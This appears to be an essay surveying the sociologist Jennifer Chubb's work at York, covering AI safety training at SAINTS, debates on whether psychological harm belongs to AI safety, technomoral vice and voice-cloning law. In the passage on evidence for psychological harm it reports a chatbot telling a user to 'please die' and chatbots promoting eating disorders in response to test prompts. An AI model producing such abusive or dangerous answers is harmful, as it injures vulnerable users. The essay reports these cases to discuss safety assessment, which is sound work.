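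Seventy-five people cannot represent British musicians or their audiences, and the combined result does not separate the two groups' concerns. A fan may mind if a song feels insincere, while a session musician may lose work. The condition about openness is still useful because a venue or streaming service could act on it.

During the fellowship, Chubb also advised Joi Polloi, a digital agency, on a tool that would let children talk to characters from their favourite television shows through devices such as Amazon Alexa. XR Stories' *Developing Voice Technologies for Children* (2021) describes the aim as safe interaction, at a time when little was known about how children perceived these devices. Chubb reviewed the existing research for the company, and the project became the case study in *Interactive storytelling for children* (Chubb, Missaoui and colleagues, 2022), which considers the ethical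 and technical sides of the design together.

This was a chance to influence a product before children used it, as advocates of responsible innovation recommend. It also meant giving advice without much direct evidence. Researchers can identify likely problems from a literature review, but they need a trial to find out whether a nine-year-old understands that the friendly character is a program.

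Chubb and Raziye Buse Çetin, an AI policy researcher, became advisers to Better Images of AI, a non-profit collaboration that offers free pictures to replace the white robots, glowing brains and blue backgrounds that usually illustrate articles about AI. The two argue that the usual pictures exaggerate what AI can do, suggest robots where there are none and hide the people responsible for a system. Artists receive credit for the replacements, which anyone may reuse under an open licence, and the project adds text descriptions to make them more accessible.

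The article also connects this work with the impact agenda, which gives universities a reason to make research look exciting. Showing a humanoid robot at an open day is an effective way to do this. Chubb and Çetin want researchers to take responsibility for the images they use as well as the claims they make. A university can follow this advice at almost no cost by choosing a different photograph, but it would take an experiment to find out whether better pictures improve anyone's understanding of AI, as it would for the effect of the soundtracks.

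## Sociology, responsible AI and AI safety at York, to 2026

Chubb became a lecturer in Sociology at the University of York sometime after July 2021, when she was still signing papers as a researcher at the Digital Creativity Labs. A university profile that includes a talk from September 2024 lists her as a lecturer, and one that includes work from summer 2026 lists her as a senior lecturer.

### Roles at York

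Chubb co-directs the Science and Technology Studies Unit, a research group at York. She and the ethicist Zoe Porter lead the AI in Society Lab, a forum for York academics who study the social effects of AI. Its motto, "Think slowly and fix things!", reverses the old Silicon Valley slogan "Move fast and break things". Chubb convenes an undergraduate module on AI in society and a master's module on AI in the creative industries.

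She is also the academic lead of York's working group on AI in research, the subject of *Speeding up to keep up*. In 2023 she addressed the subject at a workshop for senior university managers, held with the digital services body Jisc, and in a paper for the Swiss National Science Foundation. Both audiences could change the targets that her 2021 article had criticised.

Her main role in AI safety is at SAINTS, York's doctoral training centre for the safety of AI-enabled autonomous systems. The centre is training 60 PhD students in safety assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The training covers a system's whole life, because the system and its surroundings change after release. Ibrahim Habli directs the centre with a leadership team of eleven that includes computer scientists, a lawyer, a philosopher and a health researcher.

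Chubb is a co-investigator and the responsible AI lead. She coordinates training meant to keep the students' research in the public interest and responsive to the people it affects. She also helps students write responsible AI action plans and reflect on their secondments with partner organisations. A student working on a delivery robot, for instance, might spend most of a doctorate showing that it rarely collides with people, and could use an action plan to consider who wants the robot and who might lose out because of it.

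A researcher in Chubb's health AI study had worried that considering the question was left to volunteers. Building it into a doctorate means students do not have to volunteer. A plan can still become a formality, as Pathways to Impact did for many applicants, unless a supervisor or partner company is willing to change the project because of it.

### "The horse has bolted"

In *Meet Dr Jennifer Chubb*, an undated University of York interview for SAINTS, Chubb said of AI's future, "I don't really think my thoughts matter", because "the horse has bolted". She thought people could still limit the harm and help others to understand the technology. When someone proposes AI for a job that people now do without it, she asks, "can we pause and ask if we need to use it at all?"

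Chubb thought AI was moving too quickly for anyone to assess its effects properly, and that it was leaving many people behind. She wanted a wider range of people to be involved in developing it, and big technology companies to "stop firing their responsible AI teams". She also worried about AI's environmental impact, which she said researchers did not discuss enough.

Chubb's call for a pause can be reconciled with her remark that the horse has bolted if she means a pause before each new use of AI rather than a halt to the technology. A school that has not bought an AI tutor can still decide against one, whatever OpenAI or Google does next. Such a pause is a much smaller demand than a moratorium on building advanced AI, and a more practical one, since a head teacher or hospital manager can act on it alone.

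A safety assessment can also easily miss this question, because assessments usually start after somebody has proposed a system. But anyone asking it also needs to ask what happens without the AI. Declining to build a self-driving car would leave her interviewee, who has poor eyesight, unable to drive, which is a loss even though no machine caused it.

Her point about responsible AI teams is harder to assess because she did not name a company or say what the teams had achieved. A team that managers can ignore is a weak safeguard, but dismissing it still removes the employees whose job was to object.

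### Which harms belong to safety

The concerns Chubb raised in the interview were all about the present, whereas many people think AI safety is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, a view that *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls "the Catastrophic Conception". SAINTS comes from an older tradition called system safety, which became widespread in industries such as nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s. Engineers in that tradition combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity to get the risk, and they call a system safe if the risk is acceptable. They have normally used "harm" to mean physical damage to people and property, and more recently to the environment.

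In *Risk of What?* (2025), Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues ask whether that definition is still broad enough for AI. Chubb was the fifth of ten authors, seven of whom help to lead SAINTS, so the paper is better evidence of a position she shares with colleagues than of her individual views.

Fearnley and colleagues were responding to pressure to include systemic harm in AI safety, meaning widespread damage to communities and institutions, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms. The UK's AI Safety Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, both wanted safety to cover such harm. Fearnley and colleagues think this goes too far, because systemic harm builds up over years and depends on politics, culture and the economy, so an engineer cannot find it by testing a model's outputs. They also fear that "safety" would come to mean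 the absence of anything bad. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety regulator also taking charge of discrimination and of workers who lose their jobs.

They propose adding psychological harm instead. Their precedent is social media, where evidence of depression, addiction and disordered eating led governments to change the law. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological". They list toxic content, manipulation and burnout as sources of psychological harm from AI.

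The evidence for these varies. Google's Gemini chatbot told someone who had asked about households led by grandparents to "please die", which shows that a harmless question can produce an abusive answer, but not how often. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 per cent of its test prompts. It chose phrases such as "thinspiration" for the test, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get such answers. The burnout example concerns Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with NHS patients. Researchers who studied Dora predict that if it takes all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. A hospital could test this by comparing sick leave before and after introducing Dora.

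Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including temporary frustration. They say this would not make every annoying chatbot unsafe, because a safe system may still carry an acceptable risk. Whether a chatbot is safe then depends on how much distress is acceptable. Engineers have decades of accident figures to help them decide how many crashes to tolerate, but there is no agreed figure for distress. Fearnley and colleagues point to better mental health data and psychological questionnaires, and suggest working with mental health professionals, but do not propose a threshold.

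They illustrate a possible assessment with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering. The assessor puts an unwanted event in the middle, here toxic output from a chatbot. The causes go on the left, such as developers not monitoring the system enough, with measures between each cause and the event to prevent it, such as trying to provoke bad answers before release. The consequences go on the right, from minor to major psychological harm, with measures to soften them, such as limiting how much one person can use the chatbot. The diagram makes gaps easy to see but does not show how likely anything is, which is the difficult part for psychological harm.

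The distinction between psychological and systemic harm is also less clear than the proposal requires. Its cases include wrongful arrests and false accusations of debt, on the reasonable assumption that these distress the people involved. But an applicant rejected by a biased admissions program may never learn why and may feel only ordinary disappointment. An assessment based on distress would record the arrest and probably miss the bias, although both are unjust.

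The paper places bias under "ethical AI", which covers social, political and economic harm as well as the harms that concern safety. It describes safe systems as a subset of ethical ones, which is the wrong way round. If safety is necessary but not sufficient for an ethical system, as the next sentence says, then ethical systems are a subset of safe ones. It is the harms that concern safety that are a subset of those that concern ethics. Dividing the work this way is sensible, provided that somebody does the ethical part. At SAINTS much of that falls to Chubb's training, and she lists algorithmic justice and representation as particular interests.

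Catastrophe is a harder case for them, and they mention it only in passing. Their definition includes mass death because it is physical harm. But their practical objections to including systemic harm are that it is vast, uncertain and hard to test for, and these apply equally to people losing control of an advanced AI system. Anyone who accepts those objections needs another reason to treat loss of control as a safety issue. The obvious reason is its severity, which would justify developing new methods where existing ones fail, but a defender of systemic harm could make the same argument.

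Fearnley and Habli, who also co-wrote *Risk of What?*, argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" has spread both to milder harms and to new kinds of harm. By that description, *Risk of What?* would stretch the concept in both directions, since it adds a new kind of harm and sets a low threshold for it. Its authors can reply that they widen the term by one step and give a reason for stopping there.

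### How the impact agenda might corrupt researchers

Chubb's work with the philosophers Ian James Kidd and Josh Forstenzer is about damage that scholars can suffer without feeling distress, such as becoming careless or dishonest. The work began with research policy and moved on to AI.

In *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda*, Kidd, Chubb and Forstenzer (2021) looked for signs of epistemic vice in the interviews from Chubb's thesis. An epistemic vice is a trait that makes someone a bad thinker, such as dogmatism or indifference to the truth. Epistemic corruption happens when people's surroundings lead them to acquire such a vice, or strengthen one they already have. A department can corrupt its staff in this sense by admiring a bully, or by calling arrogance "confidence".

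The authors concentrated on vices to do with truth and identified three conditions that encouraged them:

- **Incentives.** Applicants had reason to inflate the likely benefits of their work and to hide the shortcomings of their own universities, since candour about either would weaken the bid.
- **Constraints.** Some forms had no truthful answer. One asked applicants to write down what they were going to discover, and an Australian social scientist suggested replying, "I'm Columbus, I'm going to discover the West Indies".
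- **The cost of honesty.** An Australian academic in the arts and humanities said that anyone too ethical to bend the rules would be in trouble with their head of department.

This claim goes further than Chubb's earlier finding that applicants embellished their impact statements, because it concerns what the embellishing did to them. The quotations are good evidence that the policy put pressure on people to act dishonestly, but only weakly support the claim that it made them dishonest. Kidd and colleagues describe corruption as a process that unfolds over time, but Chubb interviewed each person once, so she could not see anyone change. The interviewees also disliked what they were doing. The academic who complained about bending the rules called the situation "deplorable", which suggests that this person still cared about truth.

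A smaller problem is that the paper reports a second group of vices from the interviews, concerning the appetite for knowledge, but gives no examples. It also gives the sample as 50 academics and the period as 2012 to 2014, whereas the thesis has 51 interviews between 2011 and 2015.

### Technomoral vice

The three then turned to AI. In *A Vice Framework for AI*, presented at a conference in Erlangen in December 2023, Chubb, Forstenzer and Kidd (2023) warned that looking only at the moral positives of AI could make workplaces "even worse than they're already likely to be". In 2026, *Philosophy of AI* accepted a follow-up article that uses academic life as its main example.

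Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026) argue in *The dark side of technomoral life* that the ethics of AI relies on too narrow a set of concepts, such as autonomy, justice and fairness. They also criticise it for "bright siding", or dwelling on virtue, flourishing and progress while neglecting how technology can make people worse. They want ethicists to pay attention to technomoral vices as well. The term builds on their earlier ideas of epistemic vice and corruption, so a technomoral vice is roughly a bad trait of mind or character that a technology helps to create, strengthen or excuse.

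Suppose a lecturer has a week to review a long article for a journal and asks an AI program for a summary and a list of faults. The first time, she checks the list against the article and finds it accurate. She has more reviews to do, so she checks less the next time, and after a year she is signing reports on articles she has not read. Her vice is carelessness about whether what she says is true. The program made this carelessness possible, and it was tempting because she had so many reviews to do. Editors never correct her because they cannot tell that she hasn't read the articles, and her department praises her efficiency.

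This program could easily pass an assessment based on fairness, since it may be accurate, treat all authors alike and keep their work confidential. The problem is in the lecturer, and it will harm the next author whose article contains an error that the program overlooks. The best argument for the framework is that it identifies a harm the usual questions leave out.

A sceptic could accept the whole story and still question whether the lecturer's character is relevant. She may simply be responding to her deadlines. If she had fewer reviews, she might go back to reading them, in which case her workload was the problem and calling her behaviour a vice adds only disapproval. This seems the most serious objection to both papers, since the remedy in each would be to change the rewards.

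The 2021 article contains the start of a reply. Kidd and colleagues hold that dispositions grow stronger and more stable with use until they count as vices. If so, a habit should outlast the pressure that caused it, and researchers can look for that. UK funders dropped the separate Pathways to Impact statement in about 2020. If applicants had kept exaggerating afterwards, that would have been some evidence of a lasting change, though not a clean test, because the funders still expected impact to feature throughout the proposal. An experiment with AI would be easier to control. One group of reviewers could use a summarising tool for six months and then stop, and researchers could test whether they read less carefully than reviewers who never had it.

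Others may object that virtue ethics has always dealt with vice. Aristotle described each virtue by the failings on either side of it. The 2023 paper cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's 2016 work as an example of the positive focus, but Smith and Bakiner (2025), reviewing Vallor's later book *The AI Mirror*, describe its "deep concern—and some optimism" about AI. The charge of bright siding therefore looks unfair to Vallor, though it probably fits many companies' published lists of principles. The framework is more original in its attention to how institutions produce vices, which a list of virtues does not cover.

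Kidd and colleagues have a good answer to another possible objection, that it is harsh to call an overworked lecturer vicious. They compare two dogmatic people, one raised in a repressive society with poor schools and the other with good teachers and a free press. The first is much less responsible for being dogmatic. One can therefore say that someone has a harmful vice while blaming the system that fostered it.

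### Tech owners, grief and the right to a voice

In July 2026, Chubb returned to stories about the future in *How the tech oligarchy colonizes our futures*, written with Richard Tutton and published in *Science as Culture* (Chubb and Tutton, 2026). The paper brings together AI, space colonisation and technological imaginaries, a concept closely related to the sociotechnical imaginaries behind the missing-narratives paper. The title is plainly in line with that earlier paper's suggestion that powerful people crowd out other people's stories. This is hard to prove, since plenty of people hear billionaires talk about cities on Mars without changing their own plans. The best evidence would be a case of a government or an investor adopting such a vision and dropping another.

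Chubb's University of York profile also lists a project on algorithms, loss and grief. She is interested in how algorithms can trigger or affect grieving. A photo app might, for instance, show a widow an old picture of her husband without warning. Her distress would count as psychological harm under the definition in *Risk of What?*, even though nobody designed the app to cause it. In the SAINTS interview, Chubb said she also had a growing interest in AI in mental health and educational practice.

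Chubb's work on voices is more practical. With Peter Harrison, a legal scholar who leads the project, and the linguist James Tompkinson, she has been studying whether the law can protect the personality of a voice now that AI can imitate it. The team starts from the observation that intellectual property law, which protects many other intangible things, often fails to protect voices, especially those of ordinary people. A teacher whose pupils clone her voice for a joke may mind as much as an actor would, but unlike the actor, she has no lost fees to point to.

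Any new right would also need limits, because some people naturally sound alike. A rule that covered every close imitation might stop a voice actor from working because he happens to sound like somebody famous. Deciding how similar is too similar is partly a question about speech, which is a good reason to have a linguist on the project.
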